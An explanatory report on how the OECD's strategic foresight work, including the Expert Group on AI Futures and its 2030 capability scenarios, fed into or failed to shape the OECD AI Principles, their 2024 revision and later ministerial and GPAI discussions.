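# How OECD strategic foresight feeds the organisation's AI policy and AI Principles

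## The OECD's foresight unit and the bodies that make its AI policy

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an international organisation of 38 countries that compares its members' policies and writes common standards for them. In May 2019 its governing Council adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the first AI standard agreed between governments. It contains ten principles, known as the OECD AI Principles. Five cover the values AI should serve and five cover what governments should do. By December 2023, all 38 members and eight non-members, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had signed up to the Recommendation (OECD, 2024). The OECD calls these jurisdictions Adherents.

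Committees of government delegates are responsible for the AI Principles. The Strategic Foresight Unit, in the Secretary-General's office, studies how AI may develop and what governments could do about it. The unit cannot change the Principles, but since 2023 it has had an indirect link to the people who can through the Expert Group on AI Futures, a panel of outside experts that it runs jointly with the OECD's AI policy staff.

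### Foresight as a method

The OECD's *Strategic foresight* page defines the method as "a structured and systematic approach of exploring plausible futures". Unlike forecasters, who ask which future is most likely, a foresight team helps people prepare by asking whether a decision made today would still look sensible in each of several futures, including some that nobody expects. According to the unit's own page, staff bring officials and experts together, identify the uncertainties on which a coming change depends, build scenarios around them and draw out recommendations.

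Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four scenarios and deliberately give none of them a probability. In "Progress Stalls", AI systems quickly do jobs that would take a person hours, but they still invent facts and need detailed prompting and review. In "Progress Accelerates", they match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own, revising those goals as circumstances change. In a hypothetical case, a government plans to make an official check every welfare decision that an AI system drafts. If progress stalls, the rule works well because the drafts need checking and the official can follow them. If progress accelerates, the official may be signing off hundreds of decisions a day from a system that reasons better than any reviewer, and the check could easily become a formality. The government might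 therefore keep the rule and add independent audits and a power to suspend the system, which would be a modest expense if progress stalls and might matter a great deal if it accelerates.

As well as using scenarios, the unit was preparing a forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind in 2024. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a good record of such predictions, would estimate the probabilities of future benefits and risks of AI. Rafał Kierzenkowski, the unit's head, told the Expert Group that the method was new to the OECD and experimental. It is somewhat at odds with a definition that distinguishes foresight from prediction, and a minister could understandably treat the probabilities as forecasts.

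### Who decides and who advises

| Body | Who is in it | Its part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Member governments, sometimes at the level of ministers | Adopts and revises the Recommendation |
| Digital Policy Committee | Government delegates | Proposes changes to the Council and reports on how the Recommendation is working |
| Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), since 2022 | Government delegates | Prepares the committee's AI work and directs the Observatory |
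| OECD.AI Policy Observatory, since 2020 | OECD staff | Gathers AI data, incidents and national policies; supports AIGO |
| Network of Experts on AI, since 2020 | More than 400 outside experts in early 2024 | Advises AIGO and the Observatory informally |
| Strategic Foresight Unit | OECD staff in the Secretary-General's office | Runs foresight work across the organisation |

The Observatory is both a website and the team behind it. Twice a year its staff ask national contact points about new AI policies, and by January 2024 the resulting database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The team was called the OECD's AI Unit in 2022, the Observatory in most papers of 2023 and early 2024, and the Division on AI and Emerging Digital Technologies by November 2024. Karine Perset led it under all three names.

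The abbreviation "AIGO" is even more confusing because it has referred to two different kinds of body. The OECD's list of participants shows that it was once the name of an informal group of more than 50 experts that worked on the original Principles in 2018 and 2019. The present AIGO is made up of delegates who represent governments.

The foresight unit also answers to governments, though less directly. Its output on emerging technologies is subject to members' oversight through the relevant committees. For AI, those are probably the Digital Policy Committee and its working party, so the delegates who review a foresight paper may well be the ones who would have to propose any change to the Principles.

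### What the documents commit anyone to

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is, according to its explanatory notes, a political commitment, with the expectation that Adherents "will do their best" to carry it out. The OECD can also issue legally binding Decisions, but did not do so for AI. Even so, the European Union used the Recommendation's updated definition of an "AI system" in its AI Act, and the Council of Europe used it in its AI convention.

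The scenarios paper by Hobbs and colleagues is a working paper, so it commits only its authors. It opens with a notice that readers should not report it as the official view of the OECD or its member countries, and that working papers present preliminary results or research in progress. Hobbs and colleagues thank nine national delegations, including those of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, for their insights, but a government can comment on a draft, and even improve it, without endorsing the result.

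Most foresight output on AI has this lower standing or less, since much of it consists of meeting summaries. The Expert Group's main report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, has more weight than a working paper because the OECD published it in 2024 as a "policy paper" and AIGO was due to review it first. But the Council did not adopt it, and no Adherent has promised to follow it.

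At the Expert Group's June 2024 meeting, the organisers proposed keeping formal publications for subjects where the full backing of members adds most, and using working papers and blog posts for exploratory material that needed to be released quickly (meeting summary, OECD, 2024). This division is sensible, but it means that the more speculative a finding is, the less likely it is to appear in a form that governments have to take a position on.

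### The forum of 2016

The OECD dates its AI work to a Technology Foresight Forum on AI in 2016, three years before the Principles. A conference called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies" followed in 2017, along with studies of the technology and its economic effects. The OECD writes in the background notes to the Recommendation that this work showed the need for a stable international policy environment.

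That is weak evidence of influence, because the credit goes to three years of activity as a whole. The Forum is only the first item listed, with no details of what its participants concluded or whether they built any scenarios. The drafting is much better documented, and that account does not mention the Strategic Foresight Unit. The Digital Policy Committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's output into a draft Recommendation and approved it in March, and ministers adopted it in May 2019.

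### How the Expert Group on AI Futures came about

The AI policy staff and the foresight unit worked together before they had a standing group. On 20 October 2022 they held a closed workshop on future AI risks with eleven outsiders, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jade Leung, then governance lead at OpenAI. In its summary, the OECD (2023) places the workshop under an initiative on "Emerging Global Existential Risks". The unit's current initiative, on "emerging global transformations", appears to be the same one under a milder name. The participants agreed that future AI could pose critical and possibly existential risks, and that governments should pay attention before those risks grew.

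Seven of the eleven also attended the Expert Group's first meeting on 13 July 2023. One of them, Hamish Hobbs, who was at Longview Philanthropy at the time of the workshop, later drafted the 2026 scenarios paper while working in the foresight unit. Few people are involved, so similar ideas in two OECD documents may mean only that the same person contributed to both.

OECD sources give different dates for the group's beginning. The OECD's report to the Council says it was formed in April 2023, while the group's summary of its June 2024 meeting says it was announced in July 2023. The OECD's *AI Futures* page lists an "Expert Forum on Generative AI and AI Foresight" on 19 April 2023, and the foresight unit's page attaches the name "Expert Group on AI Foresight and Generative AI" to a talk on that date. An earlier version of the group probably met in April and the present one took over in July,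 but this is an inference from the two pages.

The two accounts also differ on the group's purpose. In the report to the Council, its subject is the spread of generative AI and its effects on matters such as productivity, employment and education. The group's founding note, also from the OECD, is much bolder and covers milestones towards advanced systems, long-term benefits and risks, good practice in AI safety, and the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that exceed human-level intelligence across a broad range of activities. Ministers reading the report in 2024 would have got a rather understated picture of the experts' discussions.

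The founding note links the group's work to the Principles in one sentence, which describes the work as advancing the OECD's mission "to help implement the OECD AI Principles". The note gives the group no role in proposing amendments to the Principles, but it does provide for a final report with policy recommendations. At the first meeting, staff presented a plan, based on AIGO's feedback, for governments to review the group's recommendations. AIGO therefore had a say in the foresight group's agenda before the group had produced anything that could influence the working party.

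Three co-chairs lead the group. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, directs the Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. Francesca Rossi leads IBM's work on AI ethics. Michael Schönstein, the only co-chair from a government, ran strategic foresight at Germany's federal labour ministry when the group started and later moved to the Federal Chancellery to head general digital policy.

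According to the OECD's summary, 54 experts from at least 21 countries took part in the first meeting, and about a third of them were women. Participants came from Microsoft, Meta and DeepMind, from critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute, and from the British, Japanese and Israeli governments and the European Commission. By June 2024 membership had passed 65, and some members complained that it had become hard for everyone to contribute properly and asked for smaller sub-groups. At the seventh meeting, in March 2025, the co-chairs launched work led by sub-groups on scenarios for AI capabilities and on "agentic" systems, which act with little supervision.

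The plan in the founding note was a 90-minute meeting every six to eight weeks. Members met seven times in the twenty months to March 2025, roughly once every three months, though they also answered surveys and commented on drafts between meetings.

The timing of some meetings gave the group access to government delegates. The fifth, on 25 June 2024, came straight after two days of AIGO meetings, and AIGO's delegates could stay and take part. The sixth, in November 2024, followed a plenary of the Global Partnership on AI, which had joined forces with the OECD that year, and the partnership's delegates could also take part (OECD, 2025). This is the most direct contact between foresight and policy that the arrangement provides, and also the hardest to trace. The meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, so the published summaries report the arguments without saying who made them. If a delegate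 raised an idea from the experts' discussion at a later AIGO session, its origin would not appear in any public record. The June meeting came too late to affect the revised Principles, which ministers had adopted seven weeks earlier.

### From a finding to an agreed text

A foresight finding has to go through several steps to become part of the Principles. Experts raise it, and OECD staff write it into a summary or a draft report. AIGO's delegates review the draft. If they think the Recommendation itself should change, they prepare a revision for the Digital Policy Committee, which approves a proposal and sends it to the Council. The Council adopts it, at ministerial level or in an ordinary meeting, and Adherents then decide how to respond domestically.

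A finding can stop at any of these points, and the first steps may be the hardest. At their first meeting, the experts agreed to respect diverging views and not to force a consensus, and a member later suggested publishing the range of opinion on disputed questions. This is good foresight practice, but it produces findings that are hard to turn into a Recommendation, which needs wording that governments can all accept.

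The capability scenarios show how far foresight work can progress towards policy. In March 2025, according to the OECD (2025), Schönstein presented a plan for scenarios covering four levels of AI progress by 2035, from a plateau to transformative advances. Experts objected that AI might move too fast for that date to be useful and that policymakers needed to know about 2030. The paper published in February 2026 has four scenarios that run to 2030. The experts' comments very likely shaped it, and its authors thank the group. But it came out as a working paper, and the version of the Recommendation that the OECD published in 2026 lists no revision after May 2024.

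The last steps of a revision can go quickly when governments want a change. In 2023, the committee and AIGO approved a new definition of an "AI system" on 16 October, and the Council adopted it on 8 November, ahead of the scheduled five-year review. Without that demand, revisions can take longer. The committee's next required report on the Recommendation's relevance is due by May 2029, five years after the latest revision.

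## What shaped the 2024 revision of the AI Principles

The OECD Council has revised the Recommendation twice, and the official reasons for those revisions are the best test of whether foresight work has influenced the AI Principles. In November 2023 the Council changed only the definition of an "AI system". On 3 May 2024, at the Ministerial Council Meeting, ministers adopted changes to all ten principles, although the only change to one of them was replacing "metrics" with "indicators".

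The 2023 change made it clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI. The new definition includes "content" among a system's outputs, allows for objectives that are not stated explicitly, and recognises that some systems continue to change after release. The OECD says it made these edits for technical accuracy. ChatGPT had been public for almost a year by then, so the gap in the old definition was clear without foresight scenarios.

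The Digital Policy Committee, working through AIGO, gave ministers a fuller account of the 2024 revision in a report dated 24 April 2024 (C/MIN(2024)17). The report takes the principles one at a time and gives a reason for most of the changes. Because the committee was also proposing those changes, the report is a justification, and it does not show which delegate or adviser first suggested a phrase. Overall, the committee considered the Recommendation still "fit for purpose" and in need of only an update.

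### Old and new wording

The main changes are easiest to see by setting the 2019 text beside the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Subject | 2019 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | No mention | AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting free expression |
| Misuse | Systems should work safely under "foreseeable use or misuse" | Safeguards should also cover uses outside the intended purpose, and misuse whether intentional or not |
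| Information for affected people | People harmed by an outcome can challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic | Plain information "where feasible and useful", so that people can understand an output; people harmed by it also get information for a challenge |
| Harmful systems | No clause on stopping them | Mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission them |
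| Risk management and traceability | Under robustness, security and safety | Under accountability, with more detail |
| Responsible business conduct | Not in the principles themselves | AI actors should adopt it and co-operate with suppliers, users and others |
| Environment | "Protecting natural environments" | The same phrase, with "environmental sustainability" added as a goal |

Ministers also made smaller changes, such as adding open-source tools to the principle on research and adding social protection to the principle on workers. They also asked governments to make their AI rules "interoperable", meaning compatible across borders.

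### The reasons given to ministers

Most of the reasons for the revision concern generative AI and what governments had already said about it. On misinformation, the OECD cites the spread of convincing synthetic content and the priorities of Adherents and the G7. It gives similar reasons for adding privacy to a principle's heading. It added intellectual property to the list of risks because generative AI had made it a much bigger policy concern. *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of the OECD's *Digital Economy Outlook*, reports that G7 members saw misinformation, intellectual property infringement and privacy breaches as major near-term threats. All three are now prominent in the Principles, so the G7's concerns can explain this part of the revision without any contribution from foresight.

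The OECD links the clause on overriding harmful systems to discussions of humans losing control of AI, a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom convened in November 2023 and at the summits then planned in Korea and France. The OECD's own experts were also interested in long-term risks, but the report to the Council credits the summit. This makes political sense because twenty-eight governments and the European Union had signed a declaration there, and ministers could probably accept a clause more easily if it followed from something many of their governments had already endorsed.

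The adopted clause applies to any system that risks "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour", which could include a faulty benefits calculator or a superhuman machine. It does not mention loss of control. The words "as appropriate", which were missing from the version described in the report, give Adherents considerable discretion over which systems need such a mechanism.

The OECD says it moved risk management and traceability because its work on accountability had shown that both matter to every principle and at every stage of an AI system's life. It credits an expert group for only one addition, on responsible business conduct. The wording was in line with "ongoing reflections" in the Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability, which belongs to the same network as the Expert Group on AI Futures. The environmental addition reflects the energy and water that AI computing consumes, on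 which the OECD had published a study in 2022.

The OECD explains two of the changes in much less detail. For the change on misuse, it describes how people might repurpose AI systems or use them in cyber-attacks, but cites no study or meeting. For the one on transparency, it tells ministers only that the principle would benefit from clarification.

That clarification both helps and hurts the people affected. AI actors should now explain what their systems can and cannot do, and an explanation of a result may cover the sources of the data. But the revised text asks for plain language only "where feasible and useful", and it no longer applies that request directly to the information people need to challenge a result. Someone refused a loan arguably had a stronger claim to a plain explanation under the 2019 text.

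### The questionnaire to Adherents

The committee relied mostly on evidence about the past and present. Its sources were the Observatory's database of national policies, two earlier reports on implementation, and a questionnaire sent to AIGO delegates in December 2023. The questionnaire covered how Adherents were applying the Principles and reused questions about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI that the OECD had already put to G7 members. Respondents picked their top five from a ready-made list, which is a poor way to discover unforeseen risks, although three Adherents added risks of their own.

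According to the OECD, most Adherents saw disinformation and cybersecurity threats as the main risks. However, the chart of risks is based on seven responses, and the chart of opportunities on 17, when there were 46 Adherents. "Seven" may be a misprint for "seventeen", since both questions came from the same questionnaire, but even 17 is well under half of the Adherents.

The evidence for the misinformation clause also has a problem. The report refers ministers to a "Figure 3.4" for Adherents' priorities, but its list of figures contains no such item. The intended figure was probably the chart of risks. If so, the evidence that Adherents in general wanted the change came from only a few of them, though the G7's priorities separately supported the change.

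Some respondents looked further ahead and suggested assessing whether the Principles suited "frontier" models, the most advanced systems. One Adherent wanted more work on how well the Principles dealt with the risks of such models. The revised text does not mention frontier models.

### The futures survey

While AIGO was preparing the revision, the Expert Group on AI Futures was ranking possible benefits, risks and policies. OECD staff drew up a list from their research, earlier events and members' suggestions, and began a survey in August 2023. The survey covered 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions.

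The experts scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability (meeting summary, OECD, 2023). Importance combined the size of an effect with its probability. Actionability meant how much difference a group of like-minded countries could make if they had the political will, and the organisers suggested thinking about the next 10 to 20 years. Staff also calculated how much the experts disagreed about each item.

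The two scores divided the items into four groups. Items that scored highly on both were called "low-hanging fruit", later renamed "policy opportunities". Important items that would be difficult to act on needed "dedicated attention". Items that scored poorly on both were first called "not worth it" and later "not high priority".

Staff presented early results on 18 and 20 September 2023. Hamish Hobbs of the foresight unit took the most important fifth of the items, kept those in the top half for actionability, and used them to describe desirable and undesirable futures. These futures were meant to form the basis of a scenario exercise on 9 November, a week after the British summit.

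Some members thought that people favour ideas they already know, which might have raised the scores for AI safety, and that the survey paid too little attention to the speed of AI progress. Others worried that readers would take a low actionability score to mean that a problem was unimportant, when it might only be hard to solve.

By 25 June 2024, the list was down to 125 items: 38 risks, 66 policy options and still 21 benefits. A draft report listed ten priorities of each kind. Members could still comment on it, and AIGO had yet to review it (OECD, 2024). The OECD published the final version on 14 November 2024, more than six months after ministers had adopted the revised Principles, so the report came too late to affect the revision. Any influence must have come from the early survey results or the experts' discussions.

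### The ten policy priorities beside the revised text

*AI's potential futures*, an OECD blog post about the report, lists the ten policy priorities. Some clearly match parts of the Principles, but much of that text dates from 2019.

| Policy priority | Closest text in the Principles | Date of that text |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules, especially on liability | A general duty to be accountable; nothing on liability | 2019 |
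| Restrictions or bans on harmful uses ("red lines") | None | – |
| Disclosure of key information | Transparency | 2019, expanded in 2024 |
| Risk management throughout a system's life | Accountability | 2019, moved and expanded in 2024 |
| Less dangerous competition between developers and countries | Common standards and compatible rules; nothing on races | 2019, expanded in 2024 |
| Investment in AI safety research | Research on trustworthy AI | 2019 |
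| Preparing workers for disruption | Skills and a fair transition | 2019, social protection added in 2024 |
| Empowering civil society | Working with "stakeholders" | 2019 |
| Preventing excessive concentration of power | Competition; an "inclusive" AI ecosystem | 2019, "inclusive" added in 2024 |
| Policies aimed at specific benefits | Beneficial outcomes in general; better public services | 2019, public services added in 2024 |

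The expert group's report and the revised Principles match most closely on risk management and preparing workers. Both topics were in the Principles four years before the group existed, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the group influenced the revision. The Principles may well have influenced the group instead, since its stated purpose included helping to implement them and its report uses some of their vocabulary, such as "trustworthiness" and the AI "lifecycle".

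Disclosure is a better candidate, because ministers added new wording on it in 2024. But the experts' priority is mainly about developers revealing how they built and tested their models, while the new wording mostly concerns what users and affected people should be told.

Red lines and liability rules have no real counterpart in the Principles. A red line prohibits a use in advance, whereas the override clause deals with a system that turns out to be harmful. Liability rules determine who must pay for harm, but the accountability principle only makes AI actors answerable for their systems and does not specify what should happen when they fail.

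It would have been hard to get governments to agree on either. In spring 2024, the European Union was about to ban some AI uses by law, while the United Kingdom was relying on non-binding principles. The experts may also have been cautious about bans in their report. The blog post calls for governments to ban red-line uses explicitly, but *OECD publishes report on future AI risks, benefits, and policy* (2024), a summary by the regulatory news service DataGuidance, describes a recommendation only to "consider approaches" to restricting or preventing certain systems.

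The 2024 revision also addresses issues that the report does not prioritise. The report's ten priority risks include neither intellectual property nor AI's environmental footprint, and it treats climate change mainly as a problem that AI could help to solve.

### Could the experts have had an informal influence?

The foresight work could have influenced the revision without being cited, and there were many opportunities for this. Karine Perset's team supported AIGO and, with the foresight unit, also ran the expert group. Jamie Berryhill, who presented the survey results in September 2023, had written a paper on generative AI with Perset and another colleague, and the OECD cites that paper in its argument for putting privacy in a heading. Officials from the British, German, Israeli and Slovak governments and the European Commission attended the September meeting. So did Sebastian Hallensleben,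 whom the OECD lists in 2024 as a co-chair of the Risk and Accountability group, the only expert group credited with a change.

Foresight ideas had some time to influence the revision, but not much. The Council of Europe used the OECD's proposed new definition of an AI system's lifecycle when it finalised its AI convention in mid-March 2024, so at least part of the revision was well advanced by then, about six months after the first survey results. The June 2024 meeting that AIGO's delegates could join came after the revision.

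The content of the early results is a stronger reason to doubt that the survey carried much weight with AIGO, because its influence should have been most visible on the subjects the experts emphasised. In September 2023 they converged on controlling dangerous models while preventing concentrations of power, and "controlled training and deployment" of high-risk models came first in the list of desirable futures (OECD). The revised Principles do not call for controls on training or release, and they address concentrated power only indirectly.

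The citations also support this. The report to the Council mentions work on AI futures only where it describes how the OECD helps Adherents to implement the Principles. That work appears in a table of projects, under investment in research, and in a paragraph describing the expert group. The reference list contains none of the group's output.

The group's main report was unfinished, which partly excuses the omission. But the OECD did not need a finished report to credit the "ongoing reflections" of the Risk and Accountability group. The *Digital Economy Outlook* chapter, which uses data from March 2024, also explained strategic foresight and cited forthcoming OECD work on the subject, so staff could evidently acknowledge unfinished foresight work when they thought it relevant.

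The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024), a blog post on the revision, says the Principles address tangible risks "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the organisation handles through other work such as horizon scanning. This suggests that some people at the OECD regarded the Principles and foresight as separate jobs. The post carries a disclaimer that it gives only its authors' opinions, and it is hard to reconcile with the override clause, which came out of a debate about losing control of future systems. Still, someone would be unlikely to describe the Principles this way if foresight had substantially shaped them.

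On this evidence, foresight probably at most made staff and a few officials more receptive to an override clause, and even that is conjecture. The summit's role is documented. The G7's priorities and the OECD's existing work on accountability and the environment are enough to explain most of the other changes.

The AI Principles have not been revised since the November 2024 report was published, so the report has not influenced a revision. The OECD's 2026 edition of the Recommendation mentions no review in progress. The committee's next report is due by 2029, and after that it is required to report only once every ten years, which is a very long interval for AI.

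## How AI scenarios reach ministers and the Global Partnership on AI

The Expert Group on AI Futures had little visible effect on the 2024 revision, but its scenarios reached senior officials five months later. On 15 and 16 October 2024, the Global Strategy Group, an informal OECD meeting on long-term questions, spent a day and a half on the future of AI governance. Canada and Greece co-chaired the discussion, which the organisers built around four foresight scenarios.

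### Four scenarios for governing AI

The scenarios came mainly from a grid with two axes, which the OECD calls "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access". In the ideal scenario, the global governance system achieves both, and everyone benefits from trustworthy AI. In the worst case, it achieves neither. In each of the other two, it pursues one goal at the expense of the other.

If governments required expensive safety tests before anyone could release a large model, AI might become safer, but developers in poorer countries might be unable to afford the tests. Officials using the grid would be more likely to notice this problem, and perhaps to offer public help with testing.

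The grid is a rather weak test of policies, though, because both axes are goals that the OECD already supports, which makes the best corner obvious without a scenario. Axes that governments do not control, such as the speed of technical progress, would have tested their policies more rigorously.

For the first part of the meeting, OECD members met with countries applying to join, members of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), other non-members, and business and trade union representatives. They paid particular attention to emerging and developing economies. OECD members then met alone to discuss what the scenarios meant for the OECD's role in AI governance. The Chatham House Rule applied, so the public account does not show which options any government favoured.

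The OECD says the discussions "helped shape the strategic direction the OECD takes in this area". It gives no example of a decision that changed as a result.

The experts' contribution is better documented. On 14 November 2024, Michael Schönstein told the Expert Group that its scenarios had been "a key input" to the October meeting, and the OECD summary links his remark to the group's third meeting, in late 2023. This is the clearest recorded connection between the group and senior officials, but Schönstein was a co-chair describing his own group's work. In its account of the October meeting, the OECD credits its own analysis and consultations with scientists, industry, developing economies and other international organisations, but does not name the group. The experts were probably one source among several.

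### What ministers said in 2025 and 2026

If the scenarios had changed the OECD's direction, the next Ministerial Council Meeting (MCM), in June 2025, would have been a natural place to see it. The agenda included a session on AI governance and global collaboration (OECD, 2025), a subject close to the Global Strategy Group's. Costa Rica chaired the meeting, and the *Statement of the Chair of the 2025 MCM* (OECD, 2025) devoted one paragraph to AI. The statement called for practical work on applying the AI Principles, especially to generative AI, and welcomed GPAI's integration with the OECD and progress on an AI toolkit for governments. It did not mention scenarios, foresight or the Global Strategy Group. The closest reference was a line about helping countries "anticipate and prepare for future shocks", in a paragraph on economic resilience.

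The following year, ministers discussed AI as part of industrial policy, according to the agenda (OECD, 2026). In the *Statement of the Chair of the 2026 MCM* (OECD, 2026), Finland endorsed the AI Principles and the Hiroshima process and noted that data can help governments anticipate changes in the skills they need. The statement again left out scenarios and foresight, and this time it left out GPAI too.

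These omissions are only weak evidence that the October scenarios had no influence, because each chair issued its statement on its own responsibility and had to cover topics from trade disputes to Ukraine in a few pages. Still, neither statement supports the claim that the scenarios shaped the OECD's direction.

The toolkit is the most likely sign of the scenarios' influence. According to GPAI (2026), ministers and heads of delegation wanted it to support economies worldwide and wanted countries outside GPAI to help design it. The OECD (2026) lists a pilot version among the outputs of the June 2026 meeting. These aims fit the scenarios' focus on inclusion and access. However, GPAI's members had already made wider participation a priority in March 2024, and no document attributes the idea to the scenarios.

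### How GPAI joined the OECD

GPAI began in 2020 with fifteen founding members. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Negotiations over a replacement failed. According to GPAI (2024), a working group then proposed either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or forming a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the joint partnership in March 2024, and its supporters announced it at a summit in New Delhi that July.

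As part of the merger, GPAI planned to combine its experts with the OECD's Network of Experts on AI, which included the Expert Group on AI Futures. For the rest of 2024, the governments that led AIGO and those that led GPAI would share a steering group. India, which chaired GPAI, and the Slovak Republic, which chaired AIGO, would co-chair the new Plenary, the partnership's main working body.

All 38 OECD members belong to the partnership, along with Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries, and the European Union also takes part (OECD). According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* page, newcomers must adhere to the AI Recommendation, show that they actively promote responsible AI, be able to nominate qualified experts and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members must also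 admit them by consensus.

The Plenary meets twice a year and approves the partnership's work by consensus, at its meetings or in writing between them. Delegates should receive documents three weeks in advance. Companies, trade unions, civil society groups and the chairs of expert groups can join the discussion but do not take part in the decision. A Council of ministers above the Plenary sets the general direction and endorses results.

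Countries outside the OECD have the same rights in the partnership as OECD members. India or Senegal can therefore delay a foresight paper that needs the Plenary's approval as easily as Germany can. As a result, more governments consider the work, but more of them can also soften it.

Ministers have since shown more interest in practical projects than in scenarios. When GPAI's Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, its members' priorities included live data on computing capacity and investment, AI in agriculture, and more analysis of agentic AI. The co-chairs' summary links to an OECD paper on agentic systems but does not mention the OECD's scenarios for 2030, which came out the same month.

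### Why the experts chose scenarios

The merger affected the Expert Group's meeting in November 2024, which followed two days of the GPAI Plenary. Yuko Harayama, the head of GPAI's centre in Tokyo, presented three possible projects for 2025, which GPAI's members were reviewing at the same time. The projects were a study and classification of AI agents, a search for technically achievable and politically feasible red lines in high-risk industries, and a collection of methods for making AI safe by design.

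Participants welcomed the proposals. One suggested that the OECD update its existing classification of AI systems to cover agents, and another warned that red lines might also block useful applications. Most agreed that the group should concentrate on what it could do better than others, particularly futures methods and scenarios. They proposed one set of scenarios on how AI's capabilities might develop and another on how those capabilities could affect areas such as healthcare, education and energy.

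At the same meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a colleague presented a draft of what became the International AI Safety Report, an independent scientific review that grew out of the 2023 British summit. They reported that experts disagreed about some risks mainly because they differed on how fast AI would advance. Capability scenarios are a sensible response to that problem, although the summary does not directly link the presentation to the group's choice.

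Some members had already asked for more scenarios in June 2024, before the merger, and one had suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically while other things stay the same (OECD). For instance, language models might become much more capable but still invent facts. The merger added a new set of proposals and a larger group of governments to review the results.

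### Building the scenarios for 2030

The work on capabilities led to the February 2026 paper by Hobbs and colleagues. They reviewed published research and interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jonas Sandbrink of the AI Security Institute. They asked what the best systems would reliably do by 2030, what they would still be unable to do, how much human help they would need and when, if ever, they would outperform people at most things. Eight of the nine worked at universities and none at an AI company. This guarded against commercial optimism but left out the people who see new systems first.

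The scenarios project a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In software engineering, that length was 137 minutes and was doubling about every seven months. Each scenario is based on a different assumption about how the trend continues.

| Scenario | Assumption about the trend | Length of software task by mid-2030 |
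|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | The length keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

These figures are easy to misread because they count 24-hour days. Eight doublings turn 137 minutes into about 585 hours, or 24 days of continuous work. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than 14 weeks for the same task. The written description of "Progress Continues" refers to tasks lasting roughly a month, so the projection implies considerably more capable systems than many readers would expect.

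The scenarios use the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine trial scales released in 2025, to describe abilities that task length does not capture. Level 5 on each scale is roughly human performance. The starting scores describe the best systems of late 2024, and the scores for 2030 are hypothetical.

| Capability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
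| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each scenario also has two variants in which abilities develop less evenly. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of "Progress Continues", systems become creative and good at checking their own reasoning but still struggle to learn and remember, which holds back their problem solving and social skills. This closely resembles the "mediocre futures" that a member proposed in June 2024. The Expert Group's influence on this paper is well documented, since the group also reviewed the scenarios and, according to the paper, this review led to refinements.

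Governments also had input, although the paper does not show what they changed. It thanks nine delegations, including those of Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, which are not OECD members. Saudi Arabia joined GPAI only in the month the paper was published. The paper refers readers to the background note for the Global Strategy Group on how regulation, investment and public opinion affect AI progress, so in this case one piece of foresight work clearly fed into another.

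They also credit discussions with the writing team of the International AI Safety Report and name five of its members. Together with Bengio's interview and his earlier presentation, this is good evidence that people working on the Safety Report influenced the OECD's scenarios.

### Comparing two scenarios

"Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues" have the same scores for language and social interaction and differ by one level on the other seven scales. A health ministry considering an AI telephone advice line and robots for nursing homes could make similar assumptions in both scenarios about how well the advice line would hold a conversation. The robots would be much riskier, because most will still need controlled settings such as warehouses and laboratories if progress slows. If it continues, some will handle complex tasks in changing surroundings and around people.

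The advice line also depends on metacognition, which includes knowing when an answer may be wrong. Metacognition is scored 3 in one scenario and 4 in the other. The ministry might therefore buy the conversational system but keep nurses available for doubtful cases, and run a small trial of the robots before ordering them for every home.

The scores are too coarse to be the only basis for such decisions. Under "Progress Slows", five abilities improve by less than one level, so their scores do not change. For example, a robot could become noticeably better at lifting patients and still score 2.

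### Is the range too wide to be useful?

The paper's scenarios have no probabilities attached, so they could support almost any policy. A minister can cite "Progress Stalls" to justify waiting or "Progress Accelerates" to justify emergency powers.

Hobbs and colleagues defend the wide range by saying that the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios". They argue that AI has changed very quickly and that nobody knows how long the causes of its recent progress will last. They advise policymakers to consider the full range.

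That is a good reason to be open about the uncertainty, but it gives a government no guidance on what to do. The paper does not test any policy in the four scenarios, so readers have to do the most useful part of the exercise themselves. The sector scenarios that the experts proposed in 2024 would probably help ministries more.

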